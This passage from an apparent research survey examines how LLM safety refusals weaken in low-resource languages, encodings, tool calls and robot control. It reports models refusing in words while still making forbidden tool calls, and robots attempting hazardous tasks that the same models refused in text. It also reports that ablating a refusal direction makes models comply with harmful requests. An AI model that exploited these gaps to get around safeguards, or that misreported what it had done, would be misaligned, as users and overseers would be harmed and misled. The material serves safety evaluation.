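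Dahir therefore treats the number as a gap in explicit refusal, not as a measure of harmful answers. Harmful answers changed much less than refusals did. They rose from none to 12 for Llama and from none to 10 for Gemma, stayed at 4 for Qwen, and fell from 17 to 4 for Aya. Dahir reread all 30 Somali replies labelled as answers and found only nine coherent passages, all from Gemma.

The models could write little Somali. Three of the four gave helpful replies to at most 2% of the harmless requests. Aya refused 34% of harmless requests but only 5% of harmful ones, so its refusals in Somali can't have much to do with harm. This comparison is rough because the harmless and harmful requests were not matched by topic. The best evidence of a real weakness in refusal comes from Gemma. It had the best Somali of the four and refused few harmless requests, yet it refused 40 fewer harmful requests in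 Somali than in English and answered some of them coherently.

Other features of the study may have widened the gap. Three of the models ran in compressed form, which may have damaged their Somali more than their English. The English requests come from well-known test sets, so the models may have seen them during safety training, but they almost certainly had not seen the translations. Dahir was also the only person who checked the labels.

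### Ten African languages

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including some of the strongest commercial ones, in ten languages, among them Amharic and isiZulu. The test used realistic scenarios set in countries where these languages are spoken. For each scenario, Grok 3 wrote two safe and two unsafe requests in English, and native speakers corrected machine translations of them. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 2,500 replies per model from 0 to 100 for safety and for language quality. The safety score reflects how well a model handled both safe and unsafe requests, so it is not a refusal rate.

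The table gives results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Safety: African languages | Safety: English | Language: African languages | Language: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

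GPT-5.6 Luna was almost as safe in the African languages as in English, while Llama 3.1 8B lost more than half its safety score. Across all ten models, larger drops in language quality tended to accompany larger drops in safety, with a correlation of about 0.87. Azime and colleagues often saw what they call "incidental non-assistance", where a model fails to help with a harmful request only because its reply is broken. They warn that refusal tests that ignore language quality may overestimate safety.

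Poor comprehension explains only part of the problem. The researchers also asked models to classify the requests as safe or unsafe. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted to African languages, averaged 90.6% on a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, but its replies scored only 55.1 for safety. The model could usually recognise harm when asked to look for it, but often failed to respond appropriately to the request itself.

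GPT-5.6 Luna's near-parity calls for some caution because the judge is from the same model family, and language-model judges can rate models from their own family too highly. The requests were also first written in English, so they may be easier for English-trained models than requests written from scratch by native speakers.

Incompetence can also be mistaken for safety in models built for particular countries. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such models and 10 leading international ones on requests altered to get past refusals. The international models rarely gave irrelevant or incoherent replies. Among the local models, those that gave fewer harmful replies tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones (r = −0.81). Some correlation is inevitable because a reply can't be both harmful and irrelevant. But CroissantLLM, which gave harmful answers in only 8%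 of cases, also scored close to chance on a general knowledge test, so incompetence probably explains much of its low rate.

### Models that hold firm outside English

Some models are safer in other languages than in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five commercial families on 315 harmful requests in ten languages, collecting ten replies to each request. Of the 61 configurations tested, each a model at a particular randomness setting, 22 gave unsafe replies most often in English.

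Grok accounts for 16 of the 22 configurations. On average, these gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Incoherent replies do not explain the difference, since the researchers had another model look for misunderstandings and it found them in only 2.2% of Grok's replies. The remaining six are less informative. Four are the same DeepSeek model, which gave unsafe replies only about 3% of the time overall, and two are from the Claude family. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which fits the older view.

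On a second test set, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but this time the group included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one benchmark, but the result for a particular family may depend on which requests the evaluator chooses.

The study audited comprehension mainly for Grok, and the main test set has no matched harmless requests. Some of its harmful requests lost their harm in translation. Native speakers found notable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked, including one that turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a request was in another language, but bad translations were common among the extreme cases.

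*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) took 190 harmful requests and translated one part, another part, or both into Chinese or Spanish, leaving the rest in English. Translation barely changed how often GPT-5.4-mini refused. Its refusal rate stayed between 97.4% and 99.5% in all nine combinations, including the one entirely in English. Mistral Small 4's rate ranged from 73.7% to 88.4%, and it differed by 13.7 percentage points depending on which part was in Spanish. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, that difference was at most about 5 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

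GPT-5.4-mini's result is evidence that not every model has the gap, but Chinese and Spanish are among the languages that safety training is most likely to include. Automatic checks removed 110 of the 300 sampled requests, including 17 of the 20 about chemical and biological harm. The researchers checked comprehension only for Gemini, which correctly recovered both parts of 70% of the prompts. A control with 50 harmless requests was too small to show whether the differences between combinations were related to harm.

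The largest language gaps are in small open models that also write the language badly. The evidence suggests that the strongest commercial models have small gaps in some families and reversed gaps in others. So an evaluator can't infer a model's safety in Swahili from its developer's size or from a general rule about rare languages.

### Tables, JSON and other structured text

Models also receive a lot of text that isn't in sentences. People paste in spreadsheets, and programs send JSON, a notation for labelled values such as {"city": "Oslo", "temperature": 4}. Models that learned to refuse requests in one syntax have not reliably refused them in another. However, no published evaluation seems to include both harmful requests in tables or JSON and matched harmless ones.

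This is a serious gap in the evidence, because without harmless requests an evaluator can't rule out blanket refusal. Blanket refusal would block the many ordinary users who work with this format. A developer might rewrite structured input as plain sentences before it reaches the model, but would first need to know whether the layout was causing the problem.

### Tool calls

Tool calls are a kind of structured text that researchers have tested more thoroughly. A tool call is a message, usually in JSON, in which a model names a function and supplies its inputs. A program then runs the function, for example to look up the weather or send a payment. A harmful payment may take effect at once, whereas a filter can catch a harmful paragraph before anyone reads it.

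In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals in chat carry over to tool calls. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. The prompts came in groups of three with the same intent: an ordinary chat message, a request to a model with tools, and a request that put more pressure on a model with the same tools. They gave every prompt to five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

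The researchers wrote 20 rules to decide whether a call was unsafe. One kind of rule, for example, flags a call that leaves out a required approval. Their main measure is the share of chat refusals that did not carry over:

$$D = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | D, ordinary wording | D, pressuring wording |
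|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The highest figure, 66%, comes from one model when the wording is pressuring. With ordinary wording, the figures range from 10% to 52%. The largest model falls in the middle, so size alone does not explain the differences.

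A refusal in chat is still some evidence of what a model will do with tools. In the study, Llama made unsafe calls for 23% of the requests it had refused in chat and about 48% of those it had not. Qwen's rates were much closer, at 52% and about 62%, so an evaluator can infer very little about its tool calls from its chat refusals.

The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, so false positives were rare. Command R's low score is partly due to how rarely it used tools. It made a call for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. It made a call for 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

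The study's main weakness is that it changed the wording of the requests along with the access to tools. The chat messages didn't mention tools, whereas the other prompts named specific tools and asked the model to use them. That wording might have reduced refusals even without any tools to call. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would need to test the original chat wording with tools available and the tool wording without them. With ordinary wording, replacing neutral standing instructions with ones that stressed safety lowered D from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

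Larger commercial models also make forbidden tool calls. In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira (*Mind the GAP*, 2026) tested six leading models in settings such as a drug company and a school. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each setting used known jailbreak techniques, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary requests. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five did so in 21% to 33%.

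Most of Claude's lead came from using tools less. It made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls between 11% and 24% of the time. The scoring flagged 3.8% of the 3,887 control runs, which used legitimate requests, and none of the flagged runs were Claude's. These controls checked only for forbidden calls, not whether the model finished the job, so they can't show whether Claude's caution made it less useful.

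The models sometimes refused in words and made the forbidden call anyway. Even when the instructions stressed safety, this happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs, and at least once with every model. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had already attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs that ended in a refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, which came after all the calls. A model might therefore have opened a patient's records, realised that they were private, and then declined to pass them on. That is better than revealing them, but it is too late if opening them is itself harmful, and an evaluator who reads only the final message would not know that the model had opened them.

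This experiment measured the six models' text and tool calls in the same run, so it does not show how they would have answered the same requests in chat. The direct comparison between chat and tools still comes from the five open models that Gupta and colleagues tested.

### Robots

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct comparison for robots. It gave seven of the strongest models available in autumn 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, five hazardous tasks for a two-armed robot. One task was to put a can, which held compressed air, on a burner. Three others involved a screwdriver and a toaster, a lithium power bank and a pot of water, and two household cleaners that people should never mix. The fifth was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll.

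The researchers tested the models on the same tasks in text and with a simulated robot. The table gives the refusal rate for each setting, averaged over the models and tasks.

| What the model did | Refused |
|---|---|
| Explained to a user how to do the task | 73% |
| Wrote a plan as the robot's controller | 84% |
| Wrote code to move the robot, without seeing images | 25% |
| Saw camera images and moved the grippers | 19% |
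| The same, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Saw camera images and set the joint angles | 19% |

On a physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials when they moved the grippers, close to the rate in simulation. Three of them also set joint angles and refused 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused all the text requests, refused none of the trials on the physical robot.

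The models may have refused less often when controlling the simulated robot because they missed the hazard in the images, whereas the text requests named the objects. Giving the models a list of the objects was a way to check this. With the list, they refused the power-bank task in 68 of 70 samples when writing a plan, but never when controlling the robot. Most of the fall in refusals had also already happened in the code condition, where the models saw no images, so missing the hazard in the images can't be the whole explanation.

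Perception failures were still the most common kind on the physical robot. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll. In other cases the models identified an object but did not consider what would happen to it. In the 174 runs where a model went along with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models raised these dangers in text. Sun and colleagues describe the overall result as a failure of alignment to generalise. In the burner task, the models may instead have failed to apply what they knew about pressurised cans, and so never got as far as deciding whether to refuse.

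The doll is a cleaner test of refusal because GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes identified it correctly. When given the list of objects, this model refused to stab the doll in every text sample but attempted it in every simulated trial. The researchers acknowledge that stabbing a doll injures nobody, so the text refusals might be over-refusal. Of the 69 times that models refused the doll task before moving the physical robot, 35 were because the doll might have been a real infant.

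The experiment also had no harmless tasks, such as putting a saucepan on the burner, so some of the remaining refusals may reflect general caution about moving a robot. It used only five tasks, each in a single wording, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger test. The drop in refusals from text to robot control is much harder to dismiss, because it appeared in all seven models and was about as large on a physical robot as in simulation for the six models tested on both.

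## Why refusal does not always follow the skill

A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer the same request in Khmer, either because it does not recognise the harm in Khmer or because it recognises the harm but still does not refuse. Both explanations are consistent with mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues' hypothesis that skills extend to more kinds of input than safety training does.

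A model may answer a harmful request in Khmer because it does not recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but does not refuse. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the fix is different. A model that does not recognise the harm has to learn to do so, probably from more Khmer text or more safety examples. If it already recognises the harm, its developer may only need to adjust how strongly that recognition affects the reply, which could take very little data. To tell the cases apart, researchers look at what happens inside the model between the request and the reply.

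### The harmfulness direction

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer its activations form a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Each list can be read as coordinates, so a request corresponds to a point in a space with that many dimensions. If a model represents harmful and harmless requests differently, they should tend to occupy different regions of that space. The harmfulness direction points from the harmless region to the harmful one.

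Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, calculate it from the activations h(x) at the last token of each request x, at one chosen layer. They average these over a set of harmful requests to get μ_H and over a set of harmless ones to get μ_N. The direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to have length 1:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}$$

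A request's harmfulness score is its projection onto this direction, or how far along the direction it lies:

$$s(x) = h(x)^{\top} v$$

Here is an example with two dimensions and invented numbers. In English, harmful requests average (5, 4) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v is (0.8, 0.6). The average harmful request scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 and the average harmless one scores 1.4. A threshold halfway between them, at 3.9, separates the two.

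Suppose that in Khmer a typical harmful request sits at (3, 2) and a typical harmless one at (0, 1). They score 3.6 and 0.6. The harmful request still scores far higher, but it falls below the English threshold, so a rule with that threshold would treat it as harmless. Lowering the threshold to 2.1 would separate the two without changing the direction. A real model probably has no single threshold, but a lower score could similarly make refusal less likely.

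A direction found this way might reflect the model's tendency to refuse more than its judgement of harm, since the two usually occur together in English. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Pushing a model's activations along a harmfulness direction could make the model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along a separate refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the judgement of harm in place.

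The LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports the opposite mismatch, where a model may judge an instruction harmless and refuse it anyway. This could explain why Llama refused 99% of harmless requests written in look-alike letters, though the refusal rates alone can't confirm it.

### Refusal in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. They ranked the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that developers often use for pretraining. They classified the ten languages with shares above 1% as high-resource and the six with shares below 0.1% as low-resource. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

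On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven languages in between, and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. The table gives the results for each model and for a repair the researchers tried in the low-resource languages.

| Model | High-resource: harmful refused | Low-resource: harmful refused | Low-resource: harmless refused | After repair: harmful refused | After repair: harmless refused |
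|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 13.5% | 62.7% | 20.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% | 90.8% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 5.9% | 48.0% | 6.5% |

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled replies only as refusals or non-refusals. In Dahir's Somali test, the same Qwen and Llama models mostly wrote unusable text, so some of the non-refusals here may be garbled replies rather than harmful help.

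To find out whether the models had recognised the harm, the researchers computed one harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score the requests in every language. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above 0.5 even in the worst case. In several cases it was high even though the model rarely refused.

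This is good evidence that the model often had the information needed to recognise harm when it failed to refuse. It also suggests that the score measures more than a tendency to refuse, because otherwise it should not separate requests that the model mostly answers.

The harmless requests were general instructions on other topics, so the direction may partly reflect alarming subjects or words. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a control for this in another model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, using harmful and harmless requests with matching wording and sentence structure. A classifier given only such surface features scored 0.54, close to guessing, while one given the model's internals could still distinguish the requests. But that model has a different architecture from the three here, and the control did not cover low-resource languages.

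As in the worked example, harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages in all three models. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, refusals of harmful requests in the high-resource languages fell to nearly zero for Qwen and below 15% for the other two models, so refusal depends on the direction. Adding the direction restored many refusals in the low-resource languages, but it took a larger amount than in the high-resource ones.

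That last result shows that these models can still refuse in the low-resource languages when the signal is strong enough. It doesn't show that they had recognised the harm, because adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

### Repairing refusal with a few examples

If the scores have only shifted, a new threshold should help. Aziz and colleagues used a few labelled requests to choose one for each low-resource language. One or two examples each of harmful and harmless requests were often enough to classify new requests better. With so few examples, keeping the high-resource direction and moving the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction from the target language.

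They then built a repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier combining ten directions from the high-resource languages checks each request. If the classifier labels the request harmful, the program adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations. Otherwise, the program removes that direction. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, the average harm gap rose from 0.34 to 0.55, and it grew in all 18 combinations of model and language. The best earlier method they tested with the same examples reached 0.34. Scores on a general knowledge exam barely changed, and replies took at most about 2% longer.

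Examples from the target language mattered most for Llama. When the repair used only examples from high-resource languages, it raised Qwen's gap from 0.15 to 0.39 and Gemma's from 0.60 to 0.76, but lowered Llama's from 0.27 to 0.19. A threshold that works in one group of languages can evidently make results worse in another.

Most of the test requests were machine translations, so the researchers also tried requests that native speakers had written or edited in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages. The models refused 6% to 16% of the harmful ones before the repair and 60% to 89% after it.

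The remaining failures had different causes in different models. For Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless. For Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had labelled correctly but Qwen did not refuse, even with the direction added. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two causes. Qwen was especially hard to repair in Amharic. The classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful Amharic requests correctly, but 52.1% of all harmful Amharic requests were labelled correctly and still not refused.

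The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. As the abstract states, the results show that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of these failures. They don't show that the model uses the information a classifier can extract from its activations. They also don't cover newer or larger models, and the repair needs access to activations, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. The judge also tended to overcount refusals. It disagreed with human labels on 45 of 600 replies, and in 32 of those cases it labeled a reply a refusal when the human did not.

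A developer could also fine-tune a model to refuse more reliably when it recognises harm. *HARC* (2026) describes a way to do this by coupling the model's harmfulness and refusal directions.

### Whether the direction is the same in every language

The repair works only if a direction from high-resource languages carries over to the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found that it often does in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They studied 14 languages and computed a "refusal direction" using much the same difference of averages. Removing the English direction made models comply with most harmful requests in the other languages. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had the same effect, with compliance usually near or above 90%. They attribute this to the directions being roughly parallel across languages.

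However, they explain failures outside English differently from Aziz and colleagues, arguing that models separate harmful from harmless requests poorly in many languages. They support this with silhouette scores, which compare how close each request lies to its own group with how close it lies to the other group. The score is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

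Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation well. Llama's silhouette score was 0.32 in Yoruba, higher than in German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues say that the harmful requests in Yoruba form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. They may be right, but then a silhouette score alone can't predict refusal.

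The two papers may disagree less than they seem to. A silhouette score depends on distance in every dimension, so differences in topic or style within a group lower it. The AUC measures separation along a single direction, and two groups can separate well along that direction even if they overlap a good deal overall.

Wang and colleagues tested only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the work with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

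When a model already complies with 92% of requests, removing a direction can't raise compliance much. Ivanova therefore measured the effect as a share of the room that was left, where c is the compliance rate:

$$E = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

By this measure, the English direction had a strong effect in all four languages. The Belarusian direction did too, except in Bashkir, where E was only 0.13. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English. Removing it in Bashkir lowered compliance from 87.9% to 72.2%, which gives an E of −1.30. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and depends on how reliably the model refuses in the language from which the direction was extracted.

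The conclusion fits the data, but Ivanova goes too far in saying that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail on every target. The Tajik direction is weaker than the English one, but removing it still raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, an E of about 0.63, and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English.

The weakness may come from how researchers compute the direction. If a model rarely refuses in Bashkir, the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests may have little to do with refusal. Bashkir's direction also aligned best with the English one at later layers than the layer Ivanova used, so some of the signal may have been in those later layers. An evaluator would do better to take the direction from a language in which the model refuses reliably, as Aziz and colleagues did.

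Adding the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Silhouette scores were much lower in those two languages (0.05 and 0.07) than in English (0.36), so poor recognition of harm may matter more in the rarest languages. The evidence comes from one model and from machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

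### Encodings are a different case

The same account may not hold for ciphers and unusual characters. If it did, an evaluator could score encoded requests with the English harmfulness direction to see whether the model had recognised the harm. Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this and withdrew the result.

The researchers computed a harm direction from plain requests and used it to score encoded versions of the same requests. It separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all four models. But when a model can decode a request, the encoded version produces activations close to those of the plain version, so the separation could be due to the direction having been fitted to the same requests. When the researchers tested it on encoded requests left out of the fitting, the AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, which was lower in each model than the AUC on new plain-text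 requests.

Even the lower figure may be too high, because the harmful requests were longer on average (86 characters against 74) and length alone gave an AUC of 0.65. In a related experiment, 14 of 15 encodings appeared to carry a readable signal about content under an ordinary significance test. That number fell to two when the researchers compared them with encodings the model could not decode, where any apparent signal must come from something other than meaning.

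The drop suggests that encoding may damage the model's representation of harm, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim this. They had only 100 requests of each kind and did not test whether changing the activations changed refusal. Aziz and colleagues used separate requests for fitting and testing, so overlap between the two sets probably doesn't explain their result.

Languages and ciphers may also differ. A model learns Swahili from text that uses words in meaningful contexts, and it can link those words to the ideas it has in English. But it may have to decode a cipher letter by letter. If it does this while writing its reply, it may not yet represent the meaning at the last token of the request, where researchers usually look for it.

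The failures also differ. Models refused harmful requests too rarely in low-resource languages, while most of them refused harmless requests too often in look-alike letters. Maddula found that models mostly failed to understand requests in leetspeak, as in Base64, and gave almost no harmful help. Neither of the two explanations applies to a model that can't read the request. Models still largely understood requests with inserted emoji or invisible characters, and the effect on harmful help varied by model.

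Being able to read encoded text seems to help a model recognize harmful content in it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that after a model was fine-tuned to decode several ciphers, an existing classifier detected harmful content from its activations with an AUC of about 0.99. The model had just practised decoding those ciphers, so the result may not hold for a skill it picked up incidentally in pretraining.

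### Why safe behaviour can be harder to generalise than skill

For models that call tools or control robots, another possible explanation is that the rule for doing a task safely is harder to learn than the rule for doing it at all. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, develop this idea mathematically and test it on three kinds of agent.

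Their theory uses a standard problem from control engineering. A system has a state x, which changes at each step according to the agent's action u and a disturbance w:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t$$

At each step the agent receives a penalty of xᵀQx + uᵀRu for being away from the target state and for acting. Q determines which deviations matter most, so choosing Q defines the task. Each task has an ordinary controller, which is a rule for choosing actions that minimizes the expected penalty. It also has a safe controller, which gives the best result under the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

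The agent learns from examples of tasks and their controllers, then has to work out the controller for a new task. This is harder if a small change in the task can require a large change in the controller. The Lipschitz constant, Lip, measures the greatest such sensitivity. Slutzky and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \geq \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A \rVert \left(2 + 4 \lVert B \rVert^2 \lVert R^{-1} \rVert\right)} \cdot \text{Lip}(K_{\text{ordinary}})$$

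where K is the mapping from tasks to controllers, the double bars measure the size of a matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well A, B and R line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the fraction is 1/(6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ = 0.05, the safe mapping is at least 3.3 times as sensitive as the ordinary one. With ‖A‖ = 0.2, the fraction is 0.83, which doesn't guarantee that the safe mapping is more sensitive at all.

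The proof assumes that the system is very stable, which in this example means ‖A‖ is below about 0.26. It also assumes that the matrices are symmetric and can be multiplied in any order, that α meets a milder condition, and that the agent has learned the training tasks perfectly. It relies on earlier work to connect sensitivity with difficulty of learning. In simulations, the safe mapping was consistently more sensitive, even when these conditions failed or the formula gave no guarantee.

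The researchers then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The table shows how much each agent's actions differed from its teacher's. The units vary between settings, so figures are comparable only within the same setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Control problem | Ignores safety | 1.36 | 33.8 |
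| Simulated quadcopter | Safe (avoids marked regions) | 0.61 | 145 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe (copes with disturbances) | 0.71 | 194 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer-records agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer-records agent | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The customer-records agent was a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, which learned from GPT-5.2. The safe version of the teacher was instructed, for example, to tell the user before saving personal information and to warn about invalid email addresses. On new tasks, the error rose by 57% for the agent with the safe teacher and by only 7% for the agent with the other teacher. This is the most relevant result for language models, but the model was very small. The agents also learned only by imitation, and training by trial and error might give different results.

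Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more safety training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough. That seems plausible for tool calls and robots, because the safe action depends on the details of the task. For example, checking an email address before saving it is a different precaution from keeping a pressurised can away from a burner.

The argument applies less directly to refusal. A model should decline a harmful request whether it comes in English, Khmer or Base64, so the rule does not become more complicated with each new format. If a model refuses a request in one format but not in another, it more likely has trouble reading the request, recognising its harm or acting on that recognition.

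## Searching for skills nobody has listed

A hand-written list of formats, however long, includes only the formats someone thought of. An evaluator who never thinks of the Deseret alphabet won't test whether a model can read it. Wei and colleagues tried about thirty altered forms of each request and Zhu and colleagues used 28 transformations, but a person had to come up with each one.

Automating the tests doesn't help find unlisted skills if a person still writes the list. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) ran an automated search that varied requests in three ways, including their encoding. The search had only six encoding options (none, Base64, ROT13, leetspeak, Pig Latin and Unicode variants), so it could not have tried Morse code however long it ran.

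Three kinds of search are meant to find skills that nobody has listed. One has a model invent the tasks, another predicts which skills are most worth testing, and a third spreads its attempts over a grid so that they don't all cluster in one area.

### Letting a model invent the tasks

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, here called the proposer, invent tasks for another, the subject. The same model can do both jobs. The search starts from trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and stores every accepted task in an archive.

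In each round, the proposer gets one earlier task in full and summaries of others, and has to suggest a task that is "interestingly new". It writes a short program containing two versions of the task, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. If code can't score an answer, the program uses GPT-4o to judge it. The proposer can then revise the task up to five times, fixing mistakes and adjusting the difficulty based on how the subject did.

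A novelty filter then turns the task's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and finds the five nearest tasks in the archive. GPT-4o compares the new task with these and decides whether to keep it. The comparison includes whether the subject succeeded, so a task that resembles an archived one can still count as new if the result was different. The subject attempts each task five times, and the archive records a success if at least 60% of the attempts were correct.

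With GPT-4o as both proposer and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks. A clustering program sorted them into 25 groups, including logic puzzles, music notation, legal drafting and recipes. The run cost $450, or about $0.10 per proposal and $0.34 per task kept. About 20% of proposals still passed the filter at the end, so the search had not run out of tasks that GPT-4o classified as new.

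People recruited online judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated scoring agreed with them fairly well, with an F1 of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of recorded successes that are real with the share of real successes that the scoring catches, and 1 is perfect.) The scoring leaned slightly towards passing answers, and it agreed with people least on the hardest tasks. People scored GPT-4o much lower as tasks got harder, but the automated scores barely changed.

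One of the successes the paper showcases illustrates the problem. GPT-4o was asked to describe a solid from three flat views. On a natural reading, the front view shows a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, for a total of 7, while the side view is 5 units high, so no solid fits both. GPT-4o described a pyramid anyway, and its answer was counted as a success.

When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the proposer, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. The subject was still GPT-4o, so the count depends heavily on the proposer. Sonnet also tended to propose abstract combinations, such as quantum-inspired biology, and many of these may require the same few abilities.

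None of the 25 groups in the first run is named for encodings or scripts, although some tasks involved cryptography. An open-ended search can evidently run for thousands of rounds and produce mostly other kinds of tasks, so an evaluator interested in formats should ask the proposer for them.

Someone also has to find the important results among thousands of tasks. Lu and colleagues tried to automate this but ended up picking the examples by hand. Recruited participants marked around 37% of tasks as surprising, which was too many to be useful, and a model's guesses about what people would find surprising often differed from the researchers' views.

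*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) later built on this loop to create tests for a changing population of small models. Its proposer makes tasks harder or easier depending on how many models pass, and tries to solve each new task itself, which exposes faulty tasks. If no model solves a task, the search replaces it with the earlier task it came from.

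That last rule removes many broken tasks, but it works poorly for finding capability overhangs. It would also remove from the archive a script that no current model can read, even though the next model might read it. An evaluator would do better to keep such tasks in a separate list and retry them on each new model.

### Predicting which skills to test

A proposer can list skills faster than anyone can test them. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, therefore used results on some skills to predict results on others. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini to divide mathematics into areas and skills, then computed an embedding of each skill's description. They reduced each embedding from 512 numbers to two, which gave each skill a position on a flat map.

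They then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at every point on the map and also how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that nearby skills have similar scores. For an untested skill, the predicted score μ and its variance v are

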